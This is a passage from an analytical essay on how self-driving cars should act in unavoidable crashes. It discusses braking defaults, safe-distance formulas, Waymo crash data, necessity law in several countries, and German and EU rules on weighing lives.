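These are strong reasons to brake in most emergencies, and a designer who wants the fewest expected deaths would accept them because braking usually lowers the expected harm. But if the car were about to hit five people and would probably miss the only person on the hard shoulder, she would want it to swerve, even after allowing for a possible rollover. Uncertainty about a swerve raises its expected harm but doesn't always make it worse than braking, which has uncertain results too. Hölzer himself asks how much harm a car may cause to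 innocent people in the next lane to prevent a probable death in its own. Better sensors would help a designer estimate both harms, but she would still have to decide how much harm to the people in the next lane is acceptable.

Some of Hölzer's other reasons are openly moral. He expects most real dilemmas to result from somebody's unlawful behaviour, and he thinks it questionable to weigh the lives of law-abiding people against the lives of those who caused the danger. He also values braking because it limits active interference and deliberate killing. He notes that philosophers have never agreed on why it is permissible to redirect a trolley, and that Thomson eventually decided a bystander may not do it. He suggests that one response is to stop treating redirection as an option. But philosophers haven't agreed that redirecting the trolley is wrong either. Their disagreement can justify staying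 in the lane only if staying needs less justification than swerving, which a deontologist might well believe but a utilitarian wouldn't.

### Mercedes and the people in the car

In 2016, a similar argument from uncertainty seemed to lead a Mercedes-Benz manager to a different rule. Christoph von Hugo, who was responsible for driver assistance and active safety, told *Car and Driver* at the Paris Motor Show, "Save the one in the car." The magazine reported that Mercedes's future self-driving cars would give priority to the people inside them. Morris (2016) explains in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* that von Hugo's reason was that crashes are chaotic. He argued that a car could sacrifice itself to save people outside it, but nobody would know what happened to those people next, so the car should save the people it can definitely save.

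The company rejected this account within days. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* prints a statement from Daimler, the parent company at the time, saying that *Car and Driver* had misquoted von Hugo. Daimler said that neither a car nor its programmers may judge the worth of a life, that the company had never made a decision in favour of occupants, and that German law wouldn't permit one. It also said its work focused on avoiding dilemmas altogether. Von Hugo had likewise told *Car and Driver* that 99 per cent of the engineering work went into preventing such situations. When Jalopnik contacted the magazine, nobody had yet told it of any mistake, so it isn't clear which words, if any, were missing.

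Whatever von Hugo meant, the reasoning in the published quotation starts from the same fact as Hölzer's, that a car can't predict a crash well. Hölzer concludes that the car should stay in its lane, while the conclusion in the quotation is that it should protect its occupants. The two rules often lead to the same action. In Millar's tunnel, where a child has fallen in the car's path, a car that follows either rule will hit the child and spare the passenger. But the rules lead to different actions in Nyholm and Smids' example, where a truck is heading for a car with five people in it and the car can escape only by crossing a pavement with a pedestrian on it. Hölzer's car would brake in front of the truck, and a car that put its occupants first would probably mount the pavement. Engineers could agree completely about how uncertain each outcome is and still have to choose between the rules.

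### When a car may swerve

Regulators have already written a preference for braking into a technical standard. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car in specified conditions while a person stays in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Hölzer points out that a request to take over is useless moments before a collision, so the software has to respond by itself. By his account, the regulation lets it swerve only if the manoeuvre meets three conditions:

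1. It is at least as safe for the car's occupants and other road users as braking would be.
2. It doesn't cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
3. It doesn't force a vehicle in the lane the car is entering to slow down unmanageably.

If the next lane is empty, a swerve can easily meet all three, and hardly anyone would object to it. But the ban on causing a collision rules out most of the swerves that philosophers discuss. In the earlier example, staying in the lane gives the occupant a 0.8 risk of death and going right gives somebody else a 0.6 risk. Suppose that braking doesn't help and that the person on the right would die only if the car hit them. A planner that minimised expected deaths would go right, but one that followed the regulation would stay, which adds 0.2 expected deaths each time. This may be the right policy, since it protects bystanders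 from a car that would otherwise run them down to save its own passenger. But it works like a constraint, and people who think the car should minimise expected deaths have reason to oppose it.

The requirement that a swerve be "at least as safe" also leaves open whether it must be as safe for each person or only for everyone taken together. Imagine that braking would leave each of five pedestrians with a 0.2 risk of death and the occupant with none. Steering into a roadside barrier would remove the risk to the pedestrians but give the occupant a 0.05 risk. Expected deaths would fall from 1 to 0.05, so the swerve is far safer for the six people taken together, but it is less safe for the occupant and fails the stricter test. On the stricter reading, the car may swerve only when nobody would be worse off than if it braked, and the regulation avoids moral trade-offs by always resolving them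 in favour of braking. On the looser reading, somebody has to decide how to add the occupant's risk to the pedestrians'. A regulator also has to decide how hard another driver can brake before the deceleration counts as unmanageable.

### A formula for a safe distance

It would be better still if the car never needed an emergency manoeuvre. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose driving rules for this purpose, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The three, who worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, describe the rules as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. This principle of tort law (the law on compensation for harm) requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others.

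Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident and is careful enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They don't promise that it will never crash, because a car with other vehicles on every side can't stop one of them from driving into it. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions.

The best-known rule sets the gap that a car must keep from the vehicle ahead. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

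$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here *v_r* is the speed of the self-driving car, which is behind, and *v_f* is the speed of the car in front. The rear car takes time ρ to respond and may accelerate at up to *a* until it does. It then brakes at *b_r* or harder. The front car brakes at up to *b_f*. The formula allows for the worst case within these limits, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car is speeding up.

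Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 1 second, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The columns below differ only in how hard the self-driving car will brake.

| Distance | Own braking of 4 m/s² | Own braking of 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car travels before it responds | 21 m | 21 m |
| Rear car travels while braking from 22 m/s | 60.5 m | 40.3 m |
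| Front car travels while braking | 25 m | 25 m |
| Gap needed | 56.5 m | 36.3 m |

The last row is the sum of the first two rows minus the third. The arithmetic is value-free, and anyone who accepts the inputs has to accept the result. But raising the minimum braking figure from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens the gap by about 20 metres, and an engineer can't find the right figure by testing the brakes, because a car that can brake at 8 m/s² can keep to either. The figure is a commitment to brake at least that hard when necessary, and *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) defines it as the minimum braking required to avoid a collision.

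Choosing 4 m/s² makes stops gentler, which is more comfortable for passengers and easier for the driver behind. But it also requires longer gaps between cars. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required distance, a lane carries about 1,170 cars an hour with the longer gap and about 1,740 with the shorter one. Engineers can measure both effects, but they still need to judge how many people must be spared delays to justify a somewhat higher risk of injury from harder braking.

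Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are open about this. They want the rules to be "useful" as well as safe, which means cars shouldn't drive so defensively that they confuse other drivers and block traffic. They leave the parameter values to discussions with regulators. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts the rules to help human drivers brake in time, keeps the same aim. A completely cautious formula would also cover the car in front hitting a stationary lorry and stopping almost instantly. The self-driving car in the example would then need a gap of about 81.5 metres with the gentler braking, and a lane of cars that all kept such gaps would carry even less traffic. Their formula leaves this case out because it assumes the car in front can stop only by braking. The cars have to compensate only for *reasonable* mistakes, so somebody has to decide which mistakes are reasonable.

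The same paper proposes an overall safety target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and they assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. They took this target from air bags and aviation standards. It may be a good prediction of what the public will demand, but a government that wanted to save lives sooner might approve cars only ten times safer.

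### When somebody else breaks the rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assigns blame for a collision to whoever failed to respond properly to a dangerous situation, but it doesn't settle who should be hurt. If a truck crosses the centre line, the self-driving car may be blameless whether it brakes or swerves, but its planner still has to select one.

Gerdes, the Stanford engineer who opposes treating traffic laws as hard constraints, said in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred artificial intelligence, that the difficult cases are those in which a car can't meet its obligations to its passengers and to all other road users at once. He thinks it is deeply mistaken to have the car decide whose life is more valuable. He reports that manufacturers have generally rejected that idea too, and would say they are programming cars to be safe rather than programming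 trolley problems. But safety rules affect who gets hurt when the car can't avoid a collision.

The effects of a braking default are easy to see in the cases that the literature already contains.

| Case | Who is in danger if the car brakes in its lane | Who is in danger if it swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A child lies at the entrance to a tunnel | The child | The passenger |
| A truck heads for a car with five people in it | The five passengers | A pedestrian on the pavement |
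| Propane tanks fall from a truck | The passenger | People in the cars to the left or right |
| Five pedestrians are in the road | The five pedestrians | A sixth pedestrian |

The default favours whoever is outside the car's lane, and doesn't consistently favour passengers or pedestrians, or larger or smaller groups. That may be fair, because people on a pavement have usually done nothing to bring the danger on themselves, and everyone can know in advance where the car will go. But it still distributes harm, just as a cost function does. In the tunnel, the passenger survives and the child probably doesn't, which is the result Mercedes was keen to disown.

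Gerdes prefers to start from the duty of care that road users owe one another. If a cyclist suddenly crosses in front of the car, the car should do what it can to miss him, but it shouldn't steer into oncoming traffic, because it has a duty to the people there too. This resembles Hölzer's view that law-abiding people shouldn't suffer for somebody else's violation. Gerdes's approach works well when the person in the way has plainly broken the rules. It is less helpful when a tyre bursts or a rock falls and nobody is at fault. In the propane case, the truck's owner may be at fault, but the car can't direct the harm at him. And a small child who runs into the road may have broken a rule without being responsible in a way that should count against her.

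### The crash record

Driverless cars have now driven enough to test the claim that careful driving prevents most crashes. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its researchers compare the cars with human drivers in the same areas, using police crash records for passenger vehicles on similar roads, and adjust for the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo's crash figures come from reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, and they include every crash of the relevant kind, whoever was at fault.

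| Kind of crash | Difference from human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% fewer |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research organisation, independently studied an earlier period. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes, leaving only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, very close to the company's own figure. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars did 4 per cent worse, though on a small sample.

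These results strongly support the engineers' view that good driving prevents far more harm than any rule for dilemmas could. But Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and none of its cities has much snow. Hölzer warns against assuming that a car that drives well in one environment will drive well in all of them. Waymo also hasn't driven enough miles yet to compare deaths separately. Demonstrating the Mobileye paper's safety target through driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, more than a hundred times what Waymo has driven.

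The safety gains also vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in the IIHS study, the driverless cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles also ran into the back of them less often, despite their cautious, hard braking, but only by 40 per cent. A car controls the gap in front of it much better than the gap behind, so braking early protects the people ahead more than it protects the car's own passengers and a driver who is following too closely.

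A policy of stopping when in doubt can burden people even if nobody crashes. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that put out traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before going on. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and several cars got stuck at dark intersections together while other drivers honked and steered around them. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that night without a crash or an injury. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, reasonably thinks the safety record matters more than the embarrassment, but the cars' caution also delayed the people stuck behind them.

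Neither Waymo nor IIHS reports a crash in which a car had to choose between people. The 2018 crash in Tempe wasn't one, since the Uber car failed to brake in time for a single pedestrian. But such a choice would be hard to detect in the crash records, which classify collisions by type, such as "single vehicle" or "cyclist", and by the worst injury. They don't list the paths that the planner rejected, so a car that swerved away from two pedestrians and hit a cyclist would appear as a cyclist crash. Investigators would need the planner's logs to find out whether this has ever happened.

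### How rare is rare?

Even if such a crash has never happened, it may become common enough to matter. Suppose a real choice between people arises once in every billion miles. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would face one about every 77,000 years. Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week at the time of an earlier safety update, and at that rate it would face one about every five years. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so if all their cars drove themselves, they would face about 3,200 such choices a year.

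The figure of one in a billion is only an assumption, and the record so far can't rule out a much higher one. If we knew that Waymo's 271.3 million miles contained no such case, we could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about one in 90 million miles. That would still allow for up to 35,000 cases a year on American roads. Waymo says that situations an individual driver seldom meets, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, "happen regularly" at its scale. Most of these end with the car stopping safely. The argument from rarity gives engineers a good reason to work on ordinary driving first, but it doesn't suggest that the remaining cases have a value-free answer.

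These cases are also rarer when cars drive more slowly. With a response time of 1 second and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 53 metres to stop from 20 m/s but only about 18 metres from 10 m/s. Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, points out that a self-driving car could travel so slowly that it would never have to choose between swerving and hitting a child. We don't want cars to do this, because we value efficient transport above at least some number of lives. The blog concludes that passengers should bear the risk in a dilemma, since they have chosen to put their transport first. One could object that pedestrians also benefit from fast ambulances and deliveries, but a city that lets cars drive at 20 m/s instead of 10 has still chosen to accept more dilemmas.

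Ordinary collision avoidance involves a ranking too. LexBlog argues that nobody will ever program a car to kill, because a car can't know before a crash that anyone will die and can only look for the least dangerous thing to do. Its example is Google's car, which tried hardest to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and finally fixed objects. This order is sensible because people on foot are the easiest to injure. But it puts the safety of people outside the car ahead of that of the people inside, who might be badly hurt if the car hit a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A company could adopt this order without predicting any particular death, but it would still need a view about whom to protect.

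### Training for crashes or for ordinary driving

The philosophers John Basl, of Northeastern University, and Jeff Behrends, of Harvard, think both sides of this debate have misunderstood what trolley cases are for. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, they describe "trolley optimists", who want to find the right verdict in a trolley case and program cars to copy it, and "trolley pessimists", who think the cases are no use for programming cars.

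Basl and Behrends reject the common complaint that the outcomes in trolley cases are too certain. A philosopher can easily invent a case in which the switch has only an 80 per cent chance of working, and ask whether this changes what the bystander should do. They think machine learning gives a better reason for pessimism about trolley cases. Engineers choose examples to train a learned system on rather than writing its response to each situation by hand, and examples from one kind of situation can change how it behaves in others.

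Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers on the same team. One wants to train the car only on ordinary driving, because unavoidable crashes are so rare. The other wants half the examples to come from such crashes, because handling them well is so important. The first replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and might even cause more crashes. Their seemingly technical disagreement is partly about values.

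Suppose that over a certain distance a fleet meets two dilemmas, and in each the car can kill either five people or one. It kills the five without crash training and the one with it.

| Training | Deaths in ordinary crashes | Deaths in the two dilemmas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving only | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Crash examples added, ordinary driving slightly worse | 104 | 2 | 106 |
| Crash examples added, ordinary driving much worse | 115 | 2 | 117 |

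If crash training adds more than eight deaths in ordinary driving, a programmer who wants to save the most lives should leave it out. She would put a car on the road knowing that it may sometimes hit five people when it could have hit one. Basl and Behrends think this would be regrettable but consistent with her principle, because she applied it to everything the car does, not just one kind of crash.

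The best defence of braking by default is probably that a simple, reliable response may save more lives overall than a complicated one that occasionally finds a better path. Engineers can test whether it does. Roff's advice to look at value functions instead of isolated dilemmas also supports this defence. But the defence assumes that cars should save as many lives as possible. Someone who thinks a car must never endanger a bystander for its passenger's sake might also choose braking, and would keep choosing it even if tests showed that swerving saved more lives.

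## What the law already says about killing one to save several

Designers might avoid choosing values themselves by coding whatever the law already requires. *A realistic look at the AI myth*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), comes close to proposing this. It argues that ethics can't resolve these dilemmas because it isn't allowed to rank human lives, and that technical standards and legal norms are decisive for the safe use of cars. Software that followed the law would still contain values, since legislators and judges had to decide what to protect, but designers could at least say that a public authority had made the choice.

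One test case shows how far the law can help. A car can't stop in time, though nobody has broken a traffic rule. If it stays in its lane, it will kill five people, and if it swerves, it will kill one person who was in no danger.

### A person at the wheel

Suppose first that a human driver swerves to save several people and kills someone who was safe until she turned the wheel. She might raise the necessity defence, a plea that averting a greater evil justified or excused an otherwise criminal act.

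In England, the leading case is *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884). A yacht sank in the South Atlantic and left three men and a 17-year-old boy, Richard Parker, in an open boat with almost no food. After nearly three weeks, Tom Dudley, with Edwin Stephens's agreement, killed Parker, who was already very ill. The three men ate him, and a ship rescued them four days later. Parker's death probably saved three lives, but the judges held that necessity was no defence to murder. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, asked, "By what measure is the comparative value of lives to be measured?" The Crown later commuted Dudley's and Stephens's death sentences to six months in prison.

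In *Re A* (2000), the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, whom the court called Jodie and Mary, although the operation was certain to kill Mary. Mary's heart and lungs didn't work, so Jodie's heart was keeping both girls alive, and doctors expected the strain to kill them both within months. The judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity, and distinguished *Dudley and Stephens* because Dudley had chosen his victim, whereas Mary's condition had already determined that she would die early. Lord Justice Ward compared the operation to defending Jodie against Mary, and he confined the decision to its very unusual facts.

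Unlike Mary, the person beside the road in the test case threatens nobody and will live if the car stays in its lane. The comparison with Parker is also imperfect, because Dudley picked the weakest person in the boat, while the driver would only be choosing the smaller group. English law therefore leans against the swerve but doesn't clearly settle the question. The driver's certainty also matters, because a jury may find that she intended a death if she knew it was virtually certain. If the swerve carried only a 0.6 risk of killing someone, murder would be much harder to prove, and the case might depend on whether she drove far worse than a competent and careful driver would.

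American law is more favourable to swerving, at least in its best-known model. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures. Its "choice of evils" section justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid a harm, if that harm is greater than the one the criminal law is meant to prevent and the legislature has not ruled out this defence. The official commentary accepts that this can cover killing, and gives the example of someone who breaches a dike and floods a farm to save a town. It also treats every life as equal in value. On this approach, the driver may kill one person to save five.

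The code has no force until a state adopts it, and several states have changed this section. Kentucky doesn't let the section justify an intentional homicide, and Missouri excludes murder from the defence. Wisconsin limits its defence to pressure from natural physical forces, and for first-degree intentional homicide the defence only reduces the crime to second degree. New York requires that the emergency arose through no fault of the person who acted, and that avoiding the injury clearly outweighs the harm by "ordinary standards of intelligence and morality". A designer who tried to program New York's rule into a car would have to work out what those standards are.

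German lawyers discussed the problem long before self-driving cars existed. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes a case that the jurist Josef Kohler published in 1915. A driver can't stop, but he can steer left or right, and he will kill somebody whichever way he goes. Kohler asked whether a court could punish him for choosing, and answered "certainly not". In 1951, Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a crowded passenger train and kills three workers on a siding. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. German criminal law treats the legality of an act and the guilt of the person who commits it as separate questions, so the official may still have acted unlawfully.

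| Law | A driver who knowingly kills one person to save five |
|---|---|
| England | Probably has no defence to murder, though the point is open |
| Germany | Acts unlawfully, but a court may excuse her |
| Model Penal Code | Is probably justified |
| Kentucky | Can't use the choice-of-evils defence if the killing was intentional |
| Wisconsin | At best, reduces first-degree intentional homicide to second degree |

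None of these laws requires her to swerve. If she is blameless for the emergency, she probably commits no crime under any law in the table by braking and staying in her lane. A cautious company could therefore program its cars to stay in their lane and expect to be fairly safe legally. But where the law permits both actions, the company is choosing between them, and it may be choosing the one that best protects it from prosecution. A designer in a state that follows the Model Penal Code would still have to decide whether that protection justifies five deaths.

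### A programmer at a desk

The German answer is especially hard to code, because no steering command corresponds to "unlawful, but excused". The car stays in its lane if the designer codes what is lawful, but swerves if she codes what a court would excuse. As von Ungern-Sternberg explains in *Autonomous Driving* (2017), German criminal law doesn't approve of such a killing but makes allowance for a difficult personal decision. The designer isn't in that position, because she has months to think and nobody's life is in immediate danger while she writes the program.

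In other ways, acting in advance may help her. She doesn't know who the victims will be or whether the crash will happen, so her decision looks more like setting a policy on risk than killing a person. Von Ungern-Sternberg points out that the law already distributes risks of death in advance. Some states require vaccinations that very rarely kill, medical guidelines determine who gets a donor organ, and the United States used a lottery to draft soldiers for the Vietnam War. She argues that such rules don't degrade anyone as long as they distribute the risk fairly. However, public authorities set or supervise most of these rules, so it doesn't follow that a car company may set a similar one by itself.

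The Model Penal Code's conditions are also hard to apply to a programmer. They concern what a person believes is necessary at the time, but the programmer knows only the general type of crash, and the car has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. Under the Code, anyone who recklessly or negligently created the emergency loses the defence for crimes of recklessness or negligence. So a company whose careless brake design caused the crash could face a charge of negligent homicide even if swerving was the better choice.

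In *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (2017), the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio asked which principles from English and American necessity law could guide programmers. Besides the amount of harm, he considered the difference between justifying an act and excusing it, the ban on intentional killing outside self-defence, and people's obligations, responsibility, rights and authority. A cost function that only adds up expected deaths leaves most of these out. A designer could include some of them as constraints, but would have to decide how each applies to a manufacturer, since courts developed them mainly for people acting on the spot.

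Precedent doesn't settle the question. According to SATW, there is no known case in which a court held a driver accountable for consciously deciding to run over a child or an elderly person. SATW concludes that there is no apparent reason for this to become a real problem with automated cars. But the lack of cases may simply reflect how little time drivers have to decide. Kirchmair notes that human drivers react within a fraction of a second, so people have had to accept the results as fate. A written program would give courts a considered choice to judge, which they have rarely had.

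Rules on compensation don't settle the choice either. Goethe-Institut's *Self-driving Cars A Question of Individual Cases?* describes a crash in Alzenau, Germany. A driver had a stroke, lost consciousness and jerked the wheel to the right, which would probably have taken the car harmlessly into some bushes. The lane-keeping assistant steered the car back onto the road, and it continued into the town at high speed and killed a young woman and her child. Strict liability can make a car's keeper pay for such deaths without proof of fault. This helps the victims' family, but engineers still need to know when an assistant should let a car leave the road.

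A survey can't create an exception to the law of murder, so public opinion can't give designers the permission they lack. The British philosopher John Harris made this point in *The Immoral Machine* (2020), a response to a large online survey about whom self-driving cars should spare. He accused the researchers of reckless assumptions about morality and the law, and denied that public agreement could license anyone to program cars to spare some people and condemn others. A legislature could create an exception, though, if the constitution allows it.

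### What a legislature may authorise

In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared void a provision of the Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft intended for use as a weapon against people's lives. The court held that shooting down a plane with innocent people on board would violate their right to life and their human dignity, because the state would be treating them as "mere objects" in an operation to save others.

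The court considered several arguments for the provision and rejected them all:

- Passengers accept the risk when they board. The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- The passengers are doomed anyway. The court replied that the constitution protects a life equally however short it will be, and that officials usually couldn't be sure the passengers were beyond rescue.
- The passengers have become part of the weapon. The court found that this openly denies that they are human beings.
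- The state must protect the people on the ground. The court agreed that it has this duty, but held that it may use only constitutional means, and that the passengers have a right to its protection too.

The court also left open whether someone who shot the plane down anyway would be guilty of a crime. It ruled only on what a statute may authorise in advance.

A law that told cars to swerve into one pedestrian to save five people looks similar, because it would authorise killing an uninvolved person to rescue others. In one respect the pedestrian has a stronger claim than the passengers the court protected, since they might have had only minutes to live and she could have decades.

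Kirchmair thinks the comparison with shooting down a hijacked plane is misleading. He argues that a car's software usually compares probabilities of harm, whereas shooting down a plane means deliberately killing everyone on it. He also points out that road users face similar risks from traffic, while the plane's passengers and the people in a stadium below do not share a danger like this. Road users who didn't know whether they would be in the larger or smaller group might therefore agree to a rule that protects the larger one.

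Kirchmair's first argument is weaker than his second. He thinks the state's duty to protect life might favour saving the larger group even when the smaller group is almost certain to die. In that case there is little difference between a probable death and a deliberate killing, so he has to rely on the idea that road users share the risk. Von Ungern-Sternberg discusses a related argument by the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who claim that a rule of minimising deaths respects everyone's interests because it reduces everyone's chance of becoming a victim. She replies that this doesn't by itself overcome a strict deontological prohibition.

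The two lawyers also disagree about whether a rule that cars must minimise deaths would interfere with the right to life. Von Ungern-Sternberg sees it as an ordinary safety measure, like a traffic law, that doesn't actively interfere with anyone's right. Kirchmair accepts that it interferes with the smaller group's right, but thinks the state may be able to justify this. Both conclude that the state may adopt the rule. Kirchmair says most German legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as forbidding any offsetting of lives. In Austria, Iris Eisenberger has likewise argued that an algorithm may not select the option that kills the fewest people, though other Austrian lawyers disagree with her.

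Outside Germany, the most important text for many European countries is Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. It allows lethal force only where absolutely necessary for purposes such as defending someone against unlawful violence, and none of these purposes fits an ordinary crash. Kirchmair still finds some support for saving the larger group in the *Finogenov* case, in which Russian forces used gas against terrorists holding hostages in a Moscow theatre. The European Court of Human Rights held that this did not violate the hostages' right to life, partly because they had a real chance of surviving the gas. But Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages, whereas swerving does not help the person the car hits. He concludes that Article 2 neither requires nor forbids a rule of saving the larger group, and that only a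 ruling by the court is likely to settle the matter.

Both lawyers point out that the law already counts lives in other areas. It punishes killing five people more heavily than killing one, and the law of war compares expected civilian deaths with the military advantage of an attack. The point about punishment doesn't help much, because a court can treat five murders as worse than one and still refuse to let anyone commit one murder to prevent five.

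The 2006 judgment would have allowed the state to use force against a plane carrying only attackers, if the federal government had had the power to pass such a law. The court reasoned that attackers are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning away. Von Ungern-Sternberg infers that a car may take responsibility into account too, for example by hitting a careless jaywalker instead of another pedestrian. This stretches the judgment a long way, because a jaywalker hasn't decided to kill anyone and can't end the danger once the car is about to hit him. She acknowledges that, in practice, responsibility is often unclear until after the crash. She also notes that if a bus driver falls asleep and drifts into the wrong lane, a car that hits the bus endangers its innocent passengers as well.

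### Rules written for self-driving cars

Germany has come closest to legislating on these choices. In 2016, the transport ministry set up an Ethics Commission on automated driving, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. In its 2017 report, the commission put human life above animals and property. It also concluded that nobody can program a genuine choice between one life and another in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It warned that courts judge human drivers after the event and take account of special circumstances, so their judgements can't readily be turned into general instructions for a machine.

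The commission's ninth rule comes closest to the test case. It prohibits distinguishing between people by age, gender or physical or mental constitution, and offsetting victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" under the rule, but people involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who aren't involved.

Kirchmair reports that the members couldn't agree on a consistent explanation for this rule. They cited the 2006 judgment against sacrificing innocent people. They also argued that a program that reduced the risk to every road user equally would be in everyone's interest, including the eventual victims', because nobody knows in advance who they will be. In their report, the members refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but suggested that minimising deaths might be allowed when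 all the possible victims are already in immediate danger. Von Ungern-Sternberg calls these findings "rather cryptic".

The argument from equal risk reduction also requires that the rule lower everyone's risk equally, which may not happen in real traffic. The cyclist in the earlier example, who always rides alone, would usually be in the smaller group. If sending cars towards that group cut a bus commuter's yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 5 but raised hers from 10 to 12, the commission's argument would give her no reason to accept the rule.

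The term "not involved" also needs a definition, because a camera can detect that somebody is standing on the pavement but not whether she is an uninvolved third party. Von Ungern-Sternberg sets out four ways a legislature could define who bears the risk of a car that cannot stop. The definition affects which people the car could be programmed to steer towards.

| People who bear the risk | One person in the next lane | One person on the pavement | One person in a private garden |
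|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the car could reach | May count | May count | May count |
| All road users, including those on pavements | May count | May count | Excluded |
| People on the road itself | May count | Excluded | Excluded |
| People in the car's own lane | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

She thinks the legislature has discretion. Pedestrians and cyclists create little of the danger from cars, which is a reason to exclude them. But everyone benefits from goods and services delivered by road, which is a reason to spread the risk more widely. She finds predictability a more convincing reason for a narrow definition, because people could then know where a car might go. Without guidance from the legislature, a designer who codes "never sacrifice the uninvolved" has to choose a row of the table herself.

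Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 follows some of the commission's rules. It requires an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

1. It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it takes account of their importance and gives the protection of human life the highest priority.
3. If harm to one human life or another is unavoidable, it doesn't give any of them extra weight because of personal characteristics.

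In the test case, the second requirement doesn't help because there are lives on both sides. The third stops the car from considering anyone's age, but it doesn't settle whether five people count for more than one. The Act contains no general ban on offsetting victims against one another and no duty to save the larger group. Kirchmair suspects the legislature left the question open because the commission was divided.

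That leaves the duty to avoid and reduce harm. A designer could read it as a reason to swerve, since one death is less harm than five. Hölzer argues more cautiously that a car may take evasive action only if its software can foresee well enough how much harm this will prevent, and he concludes that in practice the car should brake. A lawyer who gives priority to the 2006 judgment could reject the swerve even when the software is certain. The wording of the Act allows all three readings.

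A German decree of 2022 adds a rule about passengers. When a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it may not give those people's protection lower priority. Kirchmair explains that this "Mercedes rule" responded to the Mercedes manager's reported remark about saving the person in the car. The rule excludes a planner that openly favours its passengers, but still permits more than one choice. In Millar's tunnel, where the car must hit either a child or a wall, it would allow the car to sacrifice the passenger or to choose at random. Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks the state should require a random choice when one life is at stake on each side.

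The European Union adopted similar rules for fully automated vehicles in Regulation 2022/1426. The car must minimise risks to its occupants and other road users, must not weigh people by personal characteristics, and must not rank lives outside the car below those inside. Like the German Act, the regulation has no explicit rule for choosing between a larger and a smaller group.

UN Regulation 157, the standard for lane-keeping systems, is clearer because it forbids a swerve that would cause a collision. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires ministers to frame safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Nobody has established what such a driver would do when she must kill either one person or five, though the test is sensible for ordinary driving. In 2023, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on such dilemmas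 in the United States. If a car's automated system failed, Arizona required the car to reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning one that reduces the risk of a crash, but the state didn't address a car that was bound to hit somebody.

### Turning legal words into numbers

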